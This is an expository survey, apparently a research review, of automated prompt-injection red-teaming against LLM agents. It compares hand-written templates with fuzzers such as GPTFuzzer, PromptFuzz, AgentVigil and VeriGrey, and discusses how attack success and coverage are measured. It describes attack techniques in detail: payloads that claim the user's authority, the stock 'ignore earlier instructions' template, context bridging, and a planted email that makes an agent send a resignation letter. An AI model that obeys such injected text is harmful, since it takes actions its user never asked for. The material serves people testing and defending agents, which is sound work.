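# Automated Red-Teaming of LLM Agents: Do Generated Prompt Injections Cover More Than Hand-Written Ones?

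## Prompt injection against agents, and how an attack set is scored

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model (LLM). The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. The attack matters most for LLM agents, which carry out a user's task by calling tools such as email, a browser or a file system. The model reads the text that each call returns and chooses the next call, until it returns an answer. Much of that text comes from strangers, and an agent that follows instructions hidden in it can take actions such as making a payment or deleting a file.

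OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an internal demonstration in which an attacker plants a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent reads the planted email and follows its instructions, sending a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. It never writes the out-of-office reply. The attacker needed no password and never prompted the agent directly, but used the permission to send email that the user had given it.

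An indirect prompt injection places the attacker's instructions in content the agent reads, whereas in a direct injection the attacker is the person typing the request. Agents are vulnerable because a language model has no formal way to distinguish instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *AgentDojo*. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stretch of text.

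### AgentDojo and its task pairs

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo to measure how often prompt injections against agents succeed, and it has become the usual test bed for research on the subject. It simulates four workplaces, called suites: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive; a Slack team chat; a travel agency; and a bank. Each suite has invented data, tools (74 across the four), user tasks and attacker goals. A user task might be to summarise the day's appointments, and an attacker goal might be to send a security code from the inbox to an outside address.

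The benchmark pairs every user task in a suite with every attacker goal in that suite, and scores attacks on these task pairs. In the first version, the workspace suite had 40 × 6 = 240 pairs, Slack 21 × 5 = 105, travel 20 × 7 = 140 and banking 16 × 9 = 144, or 629 in total. A later version has 14 attacker goals in the workspace suite, which raises that suite to 560 pairs and the total to 949. This affects comparisons between old and new averages, because the workspace suite grew from 38% to 59% of all pairs, and *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes it as the hardest suite to attack.

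Some fields in AgentDojo's simulated data are placeholders, such as the body of an email, the text of a web page, or the contents of a file. An attack is a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns text for each placeholder. Every user task comes with the list of tool calls that solve it, so the framework can put the text where the agent will look while doing that task. A short program then compares the simulated workplace before and after the run to check, for example, whether money has gone to the attacker's account or a message to the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues chose a program over a second language model as judge because text that fools the agent could also fool the judge.

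An attack sometimes fails because the agent cannot do what the attacker wants, rather than because it resists. One travel goal requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. It succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-4o, though the agent often completed one of the two parts. Command R+, the weakest model in the comparison, solved only 25% of the ordinary user tasks, so the success rate of under 1% for attacks against it is not a sign of good security. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent each attacker goal as if the user had asked for it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) treats the result as a baseline for what an attack could achieve under the best conditions.

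### The hand-written templates

A payload is the complete injected text that the agent reads in one test. A template is a reusable payload with a slot for the attacker's goal. A corpus is a collection of templates or payloads, whether people or programs wrote them.

Debenedetti and colleagues compared four short, hand-written templates. The strongest, which they wrote themselves, is a message in the user's name that asks the agent to do the attacker's task before the original one. The others are an order to ignore earlier instructions, which dates from the first experiments with prompt injection in 2022; a template from an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent; and a bare to-do line. Against GPT-4o, the message in the user's name succeeded in 57.7% of cases in this comparison (47.7% in the main evaluation), and none of the others reached 6%. Addressing the user and the model by their correct names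 raised the success rate by about two percentage points over a neutral form of address, while using a wrong name for either cut it by half.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a fixed set in the stricter sense. It combines 17 user cases with 62 attacker cases into 1,054 tests. GPT-4 drafted the cases and people corrected them. The agent receives one tool response with the attacker's instruction already in it, rather than working through a task, and the testers look at what it does next. They ran every test twice, once with the bare instruction and once with a stock sentence in front to reinforce it. The sentence raised the success rate against a GPT-4 agent from 24% to 47% but lowered it against Claude-2 from 11.4% to 3.4%. So a comparison of two models on a fixed corpus can depend heavily on one phrase its makers chose.

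### What counts as a success

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Researchers count tests differently. In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues run a payload once on each pair of user task and attacker task and divide by the number of pairs. Zhan and colleagues leave out runs in which the model produced unusable output. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, held a public contest and divided the successful attacks by all attempts, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. In most of their scenarios, an attack also had to leave the user with a final answer that hid what had happened. Their 8.5% and AgentDojo's 47.7% therefore measure different things.

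An attacker can send more than one email, so ASR@k measures the share of task pairs broken at least once within k attempts. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet against five attacker goals. Making each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

The size of that rise is informative. If pair i gives way with probability pᵢ on each try, and the tries are independent, then over N pairs

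ASR@k = (1/N) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

If every case had the same 57% chance of success per attempt, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them, since 0.43²⁵ is less than one in a billion. The average reached only 80%, so the chances must have varied widely between cases, and on some the attack almost never worked, however often the staff repeated it. Repeating one payload exploits only the randomness of the model, while a program that writes a new payload for each attempt also benefits from the variety of payloads. An ASR@k figure therefore means little without k and a description of what changed between attempts.

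The tester's access to the target also matters. The target is the agent under attack, with its underlying model and any defences. In a black-box setting, the tester sees only the target's outward behaviour, never its weights or gradients. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a program that rewrites injections by trial and error, assumes a black box in which the attacker learns only whether the attack worked, for instance by checking whether the stolen information has arrived. OpenAI's in-house attacker has much more information because it can read the target's private reasoning.

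A static test replays a fixed corpus whatever the target does. In an adaptive attack, the author, whether a person or a program, revises the attack based on how the target responds. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute measured the difference on the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) then developed new attacks for that model on some of the workspace tasks, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The increase is evidence that adapting an attack helps, but because people did the adapting, it doesn't show whether a program would have done it better.

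AgentDojo has become a static test in practice, though its designers never meant it to be one. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo* (2024), written by members of the same team, stresses that the suite has no fixed injections built in. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the version in a public library of evaluations, supplies only one ready-made attack, the note written in the user's name, and many published scores are based on that attack.

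### Ten task pairs

Suppose a corpus has three templates, A, B and C, and a benchmark has ten task pairs. A and B use the same technique, meaning the way the injected text is constructed, because both claim the user's authority. C imitates an error message.

| Template | Technique | Task pairs it breaks | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | claimed authority | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| B | claimed authority | 2, 3 | 20% |
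| C | imitated error message | 7 | 10% |
| A, B and C together | two techniques | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 40% |

The best single template scores 30%. The three together score 40%, less than the 60% sum of their individual scores, because A also breaks every task pair that B breaks. This 40% is the corpus's task-pair coverage, the share of task pairs broken by at least one of its payloads. It is also the ASR@3 of a tester who tries all three templates on every pair. The order of the templates does not affect ASR@3, but it does affect ASR@1 and ASR@2. Trying A and then B gives 30% after each attempt, while trying C and then A gives 10% after the first attempt and 40% after the second.

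Technique coverage is the share of listed injection techniques with at least one successful payload. Here the corpus has three working templates, but they use only two techniques. If the tester's list has eight techniques, technique coverage is 2/8, or 25%.

Suppose a program adds twenty rewordings of A, which together also break pairs 4, 5 and 6. Task-pair coverage rises to 70%, while technique coverage stays at 25%. Suppose instead that someone adds to the original three templates one that uses a new technique and breaks only pair 2. Technique coverage rises to 37.5%, but task-pair coverage stays at 40% because pair 2 was already broken. The added template becomes useful if the developer then trains the agent to resist every claim of authority. The new technique would still break pair 2, and a tester without that template would wrongly report the pair as fixed.

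Much of the disagreement over generated attacks comes from people using "covers more" to mean different things, either breaking a larger share of pairs or succeeding with more techniques. The two measures can rank attack sets differently in real tests as well as in toy examples. Damianakis and Psounis ran two strategies of their own search tool against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, with the same budget of 529 attempts per pair. The first broke 67.0% of the pairs and the second 42.9%, but the second succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques on their list and the first with 20. Technique coverage depends on how the list is drawn up, so splitting one technique into two can raise the count without any new attacks.

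Task-pair coverage is simpler, but it can also be misreported. Debenedetti and colleagues scored their four templates together, counting a pair as broken if any of the four broke it, and wrote that this added about ten points. In their detailed results, the combined figure is 57.55%, slightly below the 57.7% of the best template alone. That is impossible if both figures come from the same runs, because every pair the best template broke also counts towards the combined figure. It is safer not to rely on either number.

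### Why people began to generate attacks

Writing attacks by hand is slow, and Wang and colleagues write that hand-crafted attacks "demand expertise and often yield inconsistent success". Running them is cheap. Debenedetti and colleagues put the cost of all 629 cases on GPT-4o at about 35 US dollars. It is therefore natural to have a program write the attacks and use the test results to guide it.

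The other reason is that a published corpus becomes outdated. Developers can train their models against any attack they have seen, and OpenAI says that it continuously trains its browser agent against the attacks its automated attacker finds. AgentDojo's strongest template succeeded 47.7% of the time on GPT-4o in 2024 and 7.3% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, according to the results that Inspect Evals lists. Damianakis and Psounis found 10.4% on Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the mix of task pairs changed, the Haiku figure is four pairs out of 97, and Inspect Evals got 31.4% when it reran the template on GPT-4o in its own implementation. Still, the fall is too large for these differences to explain all of it. The figures don't show whether the newer models resist injections in general or have only learned to spot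 this one. CAISI's experiment gives some reason to suspect the second explanation, since a model that looked robust against old attacks was vulnerable to new ones.

Researchers hold three views of generated attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that automated search finds more than people do, because a program can try far more variations and learns from each result. OpenAI offers some support for this view, reporting that its attacker found strategies absent from its own human red-teaming campaign. Others think people still find attacks that search misses. Dziemian and colleagues used a public contest with 464 participants to get the most current and highest-quality attacks. Damianakis and Psounis argue that both sides are wrong to count successes, because an attacker that repeats one trick across every task pair can have a high ASR and leave the other ways of breaking the agent untested.

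## The case for generated payloads: a fuzzer that learns which injections to rewrite

Small changes of wording can decide whether an injection works. A wrong name halved the success rate of AgentDojo's best template, and one stock sentence nearly doubled InjecAgent's success rate against a GPT-4 agent. The case for generated payloads is that, if wording matters this much, a template that fails on a task pair probably has close variants that would succeed, and a person who writes even forty templates will miss most of them. A program can generate hundreds of variants, keep the ones that work, and rewrite those, so that its later attempts start from better payloads than its first. On this argument, a search would break some task pairs that a fixed list of any practical length would not.

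A search that starts from a hand-written corpus and only adds to it cannot end with lower task-pair coverage than the corpus had. But adding payloads at random can also raise coverage, and so can repeating the old payloads, since models answer with some randomness. A rise in coverage therefore proves little about the value of a learned search. To support the case for generated payloads, the search must break targets on which every hand-written payload failed, and do so sooner than random trial would.

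Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, made this case for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. They argued that writing jailbreaks by hand takes a new round of expert work for each model version, and that human writers have blind spots because they overlook things and have habits. In a small demonstration, a hand-written template that worked on an older version of ChatGPT failed on an update, but worked on both versions when they added new text in front of it.

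### What fuzzers do to software

Fuzzing finds bugs by feeding a program many altered inputs and checking for failures. Yu, Lin and colleagues trace it to a 1990 paper by Barton Miller and others. A modern fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, called seeds. It picks one, alters it, perhaps by flipping a few bits, and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the tester has a bug to investigate. If the new input instead makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool and may alter it again.

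Keeping inputs that reach new code matters because crashes are rare. A fuzzer that kept only crashing inputs would have nothing to build on for most of its run, whereas reaching new code is a sign of partial progress. AFL, the fuzzer on which Yu, Lin and colleagues modelled theirs, favours seeds that seem likely to trigger new behaviour in the program.

A black-box language model gives the tester no such sign, so a fuzzer needs other evidence that an altered input is worth altering again. GPTFuzzer (Yu, Lin and colleagues) and its two successors, PromptFuzz and AgentVigil, differ largely in what they use as that evidence.

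### Jailbreaks: counting the questions a template unlocks

GPTFuzzer starts from 77 jailbreak templates that people wrote and posted online, each with a slot for a forbidden question. It picks a template, rewrites it, puts a question in the slot, sends the result to the target model, and keeps the new template if the model gives a forbidden answer. When it works on many questions at once, it scores each template by the share of questions that get a forbidden answer, and keeps any template that succeeds on at least one.

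Flipping bits in English text produces gibberish, so GPTFuzzer has a language model alter its templates. ChatGPT receives a template and one of five requests: write another in the same style with a different story, merge two templates, add text, condense, or rephrase. ChatGPT often failed to insert text in the middle of a template, so the tool puts the added text at the front. The output varies from one request to the next, so a single seed can yield many rewrites. Both successors use the same five operations.

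The tool also needs a judge to tell forbidden answers from refusals. Yu, Lin and colleagues labelled 7,700 ChatGPT answers by hand and trained a small language model on most of them. On the answers they held back, the model agreed with the human labels 96% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4.

The paper's best evidence comes from tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open Meta model with extensive safety training. Together, the 77 hand-written templates got the model to answer 54 of 100 questions. The fuzzer then had up to 500 queries for each of the remaining 46. Starting from all 77 templates, it got answers to 43 of those questions. Starting from the five templates that had done best against this model, it got answers to all 46, after 22 queries on average. Even starting from only the 47 templates that had never worked on this model, it got answers to 21.

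The average of 22 somewhat understates the queries the method needs, because Yu, Lin and colleagues had to run all 77 templates on all 100 questions to learn which five were best. The judge's mistakes could also inflate the success rate, since a search stops at the first answer the judge calls a success. On the held-back ChatGPT answers, the judge wrongly passed 2.7% of those that were not jailbreaks. If it had erred as often on Llama's answers, a question would have had about a one-in-a-million chance (0.973⁵⁰⁰) of getting through 500 queries without a false success. But 25 questions did so when the search began from the weakest templates, so the judge must have made far fewer such mistakes on this model, and the result looks sound. AgentDojo avoids this problem by using programmed checks.

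Yu, Lin and colleagues also compared GPTFuzzer with Masterkey, an earlier method in which ChatGPT rewrites the best hand-written template without any information about how the rewrites perform. Masterkey did about as well as the hand-written templates and much worse than GPTFuzzer. The researchers conclude that rewriting needs feedback, but the gap could come from the number of tries, since Masterkey produced five rewrites and GPTFuzzer had used 80,000 queries in its search.

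### Direct injection: counting the defences a prompt breaks

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to direct prompt injection. Jiahao Yu is the first author of both papers. The data came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player protects an account with written instructions to a model and tries to get past other players' instructions. An attack succeeds if the model reveals a secret access code or prints a set phrase. For each of these two goals, the study used 150 defences, 80 player attacks as seeds, and up to 150,000 queries to GPT-3.5, at a cost of about 30 dollars.

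PromptFuzz scores each prompt by the share of defences it breaks. Yu, Shao and colleagues also report coverage, a term they took from software testing, for the share of defences that at least one prompt breaks. This is the same as task-pair coverage, but with defences in place of task pairs.

PromptFuzz's main addition to GPTFuzzer is a preparation stage. Before the main search, it applies all five operations to every seed, tries the results on 50 practice defences, and keeps the 50 seeds whose rewrites did best, ignoring how well the original seeds did. This seems to have been a good decision. When Yu, Shao and colleagues traced their strongest prompts back to the original seeds, some of those seeds had very low success rates, so a person choosing seeds by success rate would have discarded them.

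The preparation stage also records which operations tend to produce successful rewrites, and the main search uses those more often. Whenever the helper model rewrites a seed, it gets three successful rewrites of similar prompts as examples.

PromptFuzz also stops testing weak prompts early, because a full test takes 150 queries. It drops a prompt once that prompt can no longer reach half the best success rate so far. For example, if the best prompt has broken 90 of the 150 defences (60%), a new prompt must be able to reach 45. One that has broken 3 of the first 110 can reach 43 at most, so the tool stops testing it and leaves it out of the pool, even though it broke three defences.

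The most direct evidence comes from the defences that none of the 80 seeds broke, 38 for the access code and 30 for the set phrase. Starting from seeds that had all failed, PromptFuzz broke 68% of the first group and 97% of the second, so a search can break targets that a sizeable list of human attacks does not. But the human baseline was weak, because the players had written their attacks against other defences and each attack got only one try per defence. Trying 80 seeds on 150 defences takes 12,000 queries, less than a tenth of the main search's budget.

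On the set-phrase task, PromptFuzz's additions mostly helped the search find one very strong prompt, and a plainer search broke nearly as many defences. Removing the early stop cut the success rate of the best single prompt from 75% to 41%, but coverage stayed at 98%. Removing the ranking of seeds also cut the best prompt to 41%, and coverage fell only to 95%. On the harder access-code task, the additions together increased coverage. PromptFuzz covered 93% of the defences, compared with 80% for a version of GPTFuzzer adapted to injection with the same budget and 75% for the seeds. No single addition accounted for more than about five points of coverage.

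Yu, Shao and colleagues then entered the live game with ten of their generated prompts. After two hours they ranked seventh among more than 4,000 accounts. They had broken into four of the other nine accounts in the top ten, but none of the top four. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,940 examples to make it resist injection. The best seed's success rate fell below 5%, but a new search against the tuned model still broke over 40% of the defences.

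### An agent that gives back one bit

An agent is harder to fuzz than a chatbot. In both earlier settings the attacker controls the whole message and reads the reply. Someone attacking an agent controls one product review or one calendar entry, which the agent may come across halfway through a task, and never sees what the agent tells its user. Wang and colleagues built AgentVigil for this setting. (Earlier versions of the paper called the tool AgentFuzzer and AgentXploit.)

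The threat model assumes an honest user who sets ordinary tasks. The attacker has the same access to the agent as any customer, and so can rehearse on tasks like those the victim will set. During rehearsal, the attacker can change only outside data and learns only whether each attack succeeded. The threat model excludes misuse by the agent's own user and attacks on the servers the agent runs on.

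Each test gives the fuzzer only a yes or a no, and Wang and colleagues warn that fuzzing with so little feedback can do no better than random search. They offer three remedies: good starting templates, a score that gives credit for breaking new task pairs, and a rule for choosing which template to rewrite next. The score depends on trying each template on many task pairs, since sixteen tests of the same template give a success rate.

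The starting templates come from published research, online sources and the team's own ideas. Some use role-play, some imitate the markers that separate parts of a prompt, and some disguise the instruction to get past detectors. Each has slots for details such as the attacker's goal, the model's name and the user's task. Including the user's task is a strong assumption, since someone who plants a review on a shopping site will rarely know what a reader's agent has been asked to do.

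AgentVigil then runs as a loop:

1. It tries every starting template on a set of task pairs and gives each a score. These are the first seeds.
2. It selects one seed, or two if the next operation is a merge.
3. It picks one of the five rewriting operations at random, and a small helper model, GPT-4o-mini in the experiments, writes a new template.
4. It fills the slots, plants the payload in the simulated workplace, and runs the agent on a sample of task pairs. The benchmark's own checks determine whether each attacker goal came about.
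5. It scores the new template, notes any pair that has fallen for the first time, adds the template to the pool, and returns to step 2.

Wang and colleagues kept the rewriting simple on purpose. They do not weight the operations by past success, as PromptFuzz does, and they tell the helper model nothing about prompt injection tactics beyond what the template contains. They argue that this avoids bias and lets a cheap model do the rewriting, and they suggest that one the size of Llama-3-8B would be enough.

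On AgentDojo, the fuzzer ran for ten rounds and wrote three new templates in each, 30 in total. On VWA-adv, a benchmark for agents that use websites, it wrote 100. Testing a template means running an agent through a complete task with all its tool calls, which takes much more computation than asking a chatbot one question, so PromptFuzz's 150,000 queries would be hard to match. With so few rewrites, the choice of which templates to rewrite matters a great deal.

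Wang and colleagues report that this loop reached success rates of 71% against an o3-mini agent on AgentDojo and 70% against a GPT-4o agent on VWA-adv, nearly double the rates of the benchmarks' hand-written attacks.

### Scoring a new template

AgentVigil's answer to the missing code paths is the task pair that has never fallen before. A new template's score is its success rate plus a bonus for first breaks:

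seed score = ASR + coverage factor × (newly broken pairs / pairs tried)

Suppose a new template breaks 8 of 16 pairs, including 2 that no earlier template had broken. With a coverage factor of 0.5, it scores 8/16 + 0.5 × 2/16 = 0.5625. A second template that breaks 6 pairs, 4 of them for the first time, scores 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.50 and ranks lower. With a factor of 2, the order reverses, and the first template scores 0.75 and the second 0.875. The factor therefore sets how much overall success the search will trade for breaking new pairs. Wang and colleagues do not say what value they used.

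In the paper's pseudocode, the line that adds to the bonus doesn't check whether the pair has been broken before. That condition appears only in a comment and in the main text. A programmer who copied the line as printed would award the bonus for every success. The first template would then score 0.75, and every score would be the success rate times the same constant, so the coverage term would not affect how templates are ranked.

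Even with the condition in place, the bonus depends on the order of testing, because a template gets it only for pairs that no earlier template has broken. If two templates break the same 8 of 16 pairs, the one tested first would score 0.75 and the other 0.50, and AgentVigil does not rescore them. If the starting templates are scored the same way, as the description of the loop suggests, they receive much of the bonus before the rewriting starts.

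The scores are also rough. To save money, Wang and colleagues tried each new AgentDojo template on a random quarter of the user tasks and attacker goals in each suite. If that comes to about 36 of the 142 pairs in their search set, a template with a true success rate of 50% will score between 42% and 58% about two times in three. The gap of 0.06 between the two templates in the example would be well within that noise.

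### Choosing what to rewrite next

Choosing between a seed that has done well and one that has had few trials is an old problem in statistics. The usual illustration is a gambler who must divide money between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. UCB1, a rule that Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer analysed in 2002, adds a bonus to each machine's average payout and has the gambler play the machine with the highest sum. A machine's bonus shrinks each time the gambler plays it and grows slowly while the gambler plays others.

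GPTFuzzer has a version of this rule. For a seed with average reward r̄ that the program has selected n times in N rounds, the value is

r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where c sets the weight of the bonus. Yu, Lin and colleagues tested what the choice of seed is worth. They ran the search against Llama-2-7B-Chat several times with the same 77 templates, changing only the selection rule. With seeds picked at random, the best template the search found unlocked 37% of the questions. With the rule above it unlocked 55%, and with a tree search that the team designed, 60%. The best five templates together unlocked 55%, 81% and 87%. This is better evidence for feedback than the Masterkey comparison, because the budget did not change. It may even understate the value of feedback, since the random version also kept only templates that had worked. Yu, Lin and colleagues give one figure for each rule,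 with no spread across repeated runs. The gap between random choice and the rule is wide enough to take seriously, but the five points between the rule and the tree search may not be.

AgentVigil uses a close relative of the same formula:

selection value = score + C × √( ln(total visits + 1) / (visits + ε) )

Here "score" is the seed score from the previous step, C sets the weight of the bonus, and ε is a tiny constant. Suppose the pool has two seeds. Seed A has a score of 0.60 and 9 visits, and seed B has a score of 0.45 and 1 visit, for a total of 10 visits.

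| C | Seed A | Seed B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 + 0.26 = 0.86 | 0.45 + 0.77 = 1.22 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 | A |

The two seeds tie when C is about 0.145. With C at 0.5, and ignoring new templates that join the pool along the way, the program would rewrite B three times before B's bonus shrank enough for A to rank first again.

ε belongs in the denominator, beside the visit count, where it prevents division by zero. When a new template joins the pool, AgentVigil adds one visit to each of its ancestors and none to the new template itself. A template's visit count is therefore the number of templates descended from it, which is zero for a new template.

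Taken literally, this gives a new template a very large bonus. If ε is a millionth, C is 0.1 and there are 10 total visits, a template with no visits gets a bonus of about 155, while no score can exceed 1 plus the coverage factor. Any template without descendants would therefore beat any template with them. Since every rewrite adds another template without descendants, the program would always rewrite the best-scoring template it had not yet rewritten, and C would hardly matter. Wang and colleagues give neither the value of ε nor the visit count at which a template starts. If templates start at one visit, or if ε is close to 1, as the corresponding term in GPTFuzzer's formula is, the rule behaves as in the table.

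### How far this is Monte Carlo tree search

Wang and colleagues describe their selection rule as based on Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. In its standard form, the program keeps a tree of positions with the current one at the root. Starting there, it repeatedly takes the branch that scores highest on a UCB-type formula until it reaches the edge of the tree. It then adds a new position and plays random moves to the end of the game, which is called a playout. Finally, it uses the result to update the average of every position on the path, so branches that keep leading to wins score higher on later passes.

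GPTFuzzer's tree search keeps most of the standard method. The 77 starting templates sit below the root, and each rewrite sits below the template it came from. The program walks down to a leaf, rewrites the template there, tests the result on the target instead of running a playout, and passes the reward back up the path. Yu, Lin and colleagues made two changes. A standard walk always ends at a leaf, so a template with descendants would never be rewritten again. They therefore let the walk stop early at random. They also subtract from the reward an amount that grows with the length of the path, down to a minimum reward, so that one long line of rewrites does not take up the whole search.

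AgentVigil keeps much less of Monte Carlo tree search. It records which template came from which in a tree, and visit counts travel up that tree. But it selects seeds by computing a value for every seed in the pool and taking the highest, or the highest two for a merge, instead of walking down from a root. It has no playouts and passes no scores back, so it is more exactly described as a bandit algorithm that also records each template's ancestry. Wang and colleagues say they preferred this because testing each new seed is resource-intensive and they did not want a method that needs a deep tree. That is reasonable with 30 new templates to place.

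In GPTFuzzer, a seed's value rises when its rewrites succeed, because their rewards count toward its average. In AgentVigil, a seed's score comes from its own test and never changes. Each descendant only adds a visit, which lowers the seed's selection value whether or not the descendant succeeded. AgentVigil can still select a good rewrite directly, but its scores don't reflect that a mediocre seed keeps producing excellent rewrites. It would have to reach such a seed through its exploration bonus. Yu, Shao and colleagues found that their strongest prompts came from seeds like this, so PromptFuzz ranks its starting seeds by the success of their rewrites.

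### What a rewrite inherits

All three tools start from templates that people wrote. Yu, Lin and colleagues list this as a limit of their own tool, since the new templates often share phrases or structure with the old ones and the search seldom finds a new pattern of attack. Singh, Murillo and colleagues (2026) write in *MIRROR* that existing red-teaming methods often recycle known templates. They measured exact duplication of 73–84% on benchmarks for one related attack, in which an attacker plants poisoned text among the documents an agent consults. Their own tree search adds an explicit requirement for novelty. Other designs, such as Tree of Attacks with Pruning, have the attacking model revise its prompt in response to the target's replies.

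Dependence on the starting corpus limits technique coverage more than task-pair coverage. Shortening, expanding or rephrasing a template doesn't change its technique, and asking for a similar template usually produces the same technique with a new story. This kind of search will therefore tend to use the techniques in its starting corpus more fully without adding many new ones.

Merging is the operation most likely to be an exception. Yu, Lin and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer with one operation at a time. The strongest template from merging got the model to answer 47% of the questions, compared with 39% for the next best operation and 60% for all five together. A template that combines a role to play with a false claim of authority may succeed where either trick alone fails.

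## Other searches: richer feedback, branching conversations and trained attackers

AgentVigil's only feedback from each run of the agent is whether the attack succeeded, and on a resistant target it nearly always fails. A template that the agent ignores and one that brings it within one tool call of the attacker's goal both score zero, so the scores don't show which is more worth rewriting. Several groups have built searches that use richer feedback or explore in a different way. Others train a model to write injections before the test begins.

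### Watching the tool calls

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) puts a few lines of logging code around each of the agent's tools, so every run records which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments. Software testers call this grey-box testing because the tester sees only part of what happens inside the target. VeriGrey looks for new sequences of tool calls, since the agent's behaviour shows in its choice of tools. Software fuzzers look for newly executed code, which reveals little about an agent because much the same code runs whatever the model decides to do.

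The search takes one user task at a time:

1. It puts each of the suite's attacker goals into a standard hand-written template, a message in the user's name, and runs the agent once on each result. These payloads are the first seeds.
2. It picks a seed and decides how many rewrites to make. The seed earns one rewrite if it led the agent to a tool that no earlier run had used, one for a new transition between two tools, and one for a new sequence overall.
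3. A language model writes each new payload. It sees the attacker's goal, the old payload, the tool calls that the agent made in response, and a guess at the user's task.
4. The program runs the agent again. If the attacker's goal comes about, the payload goes on the list of vulnerabilities. If the payload fails but produces a new sequence of calls, it becomes a seed.

AgentVigil prefers to rewrite templates that have worked, while VeriGrey rewrites failed attempts that changed what the agent did. This suits VeriGrey's aim, since once an attack has achieved a goal for a given user task, achieving it again adds nothing.

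The record of tool calls helps because payloads fail for different reasons. If the agent ignores the injected instruction, the next payload needs a better pretext. If the agent tries to obey but picks the wrong tool, the next payload needs clearer directions. In a test on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the agent tried and failed twice to carry out one attacker goal, using a new shell command each time, before a later attempt succeeded. A fuzzer that records only success or failure would have scored those two attempts the same as a payload the agent ignored.

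The signal may fire on almost every run, because Zhang and colleagues count a call's arguments as part of its label. If the program compares full labels, a run in which the agent only words a search differently would count as new behaviour.

VeriGrey also requires its rewriting model to present the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task, which Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. Like AgentVigil's slot for the user's task, this assumes more knowledge than an outside attacker usually has, but they describe VeriGrey as a tool for defenders, who can choose the task themselves.

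### How much of the gain comes from feedback

The main experiment ran the search on all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, with at most 100 agent runs per user task, or about ten per task pair. The score is the share of attacker goals that succeed at least once, averaged over user tasks. A user task in the Slack suite, with five attacker goals, therefore counts as much as one in the workspace suite, with 14. The number of pairs broken can be calculated from the results for each suite, so the table also gives task-pair coverage.

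| Target model | Plain fuzzer, average over user tasks | VeriGrey, average over user tasks | Plain fuzzer, task-pair coverage | VeriGrey, task-pair coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 29.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 26.2% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 58.0% | 75.6% |

Zhang and colleagues wrote the plain fuzzer themselves because AgentVigil's code was not public. It keeps every rewrite and rewrites each seed once, without AgentVigil's scores or selection rule, so the 33-point gain on GPT-4.1 is over a weaker search than AgentVigil. The 33 points also don't measure a gain over hand-written attacks, because both programs start from the same hand-written template. The paper gives no separate figure for the pairs that this template broke in the opening round.

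Zhang and colleagues then removed one part of VeriGrey at a time, using GPT-4.1. Without the feedback from tool calls, the average success rate fell from 70.7% to 59.6%. Without the links to the user's task, it fell to 44.0%, not far above the plain fuzzer. Most of the gain therefore comes from the payloads' content. The feedback matters most on the goals that AgentDojo's designers rated hard, where removing it cut the success rate from 43.3% to 21.6%. Hard goals usually take more steps, so there is more partial progress for the feedback to detect.

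This result changes the case for generating payloads, because a program can write a separate message for each pair of user task and attacker goal. A person could also write such a message, and might do it better, but a fixed corpus would need 949 of them to cover every pair in the current AgentDojo.

The tailored payloads also held up better against some defences. On a third of the benchmark, repeating the user's request after every tool call cut the plain fuzzer's average from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A filter that makes the agent list the tools it needs in advance and blocks all others cut VeriGrey's average to 17.4%. This filter still works when the agent tries to follow the payload. However, agents finished 85.0% of user tasks without an injection and only 42.2% under VeriGrey, so many users would have noticed that something had gone wrong.

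The closest thing to a comparison with human attackers is a test on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people extend with "skills", each a script with written instructions. Zhang and colleagues took ten malicious skills from OpenClaw's public marketplace. One of the ten original skills succeeded on each of the three models tested. After VeriGrey rewrote them, using up to 20 runs per skill, ten succeeded on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. This is strong evidence that feedback from the target helps. But the skills' makers may never have tested them on these models, so the experiment doesn't show what a person could do with the same 20 runs.

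### A tree of conversations

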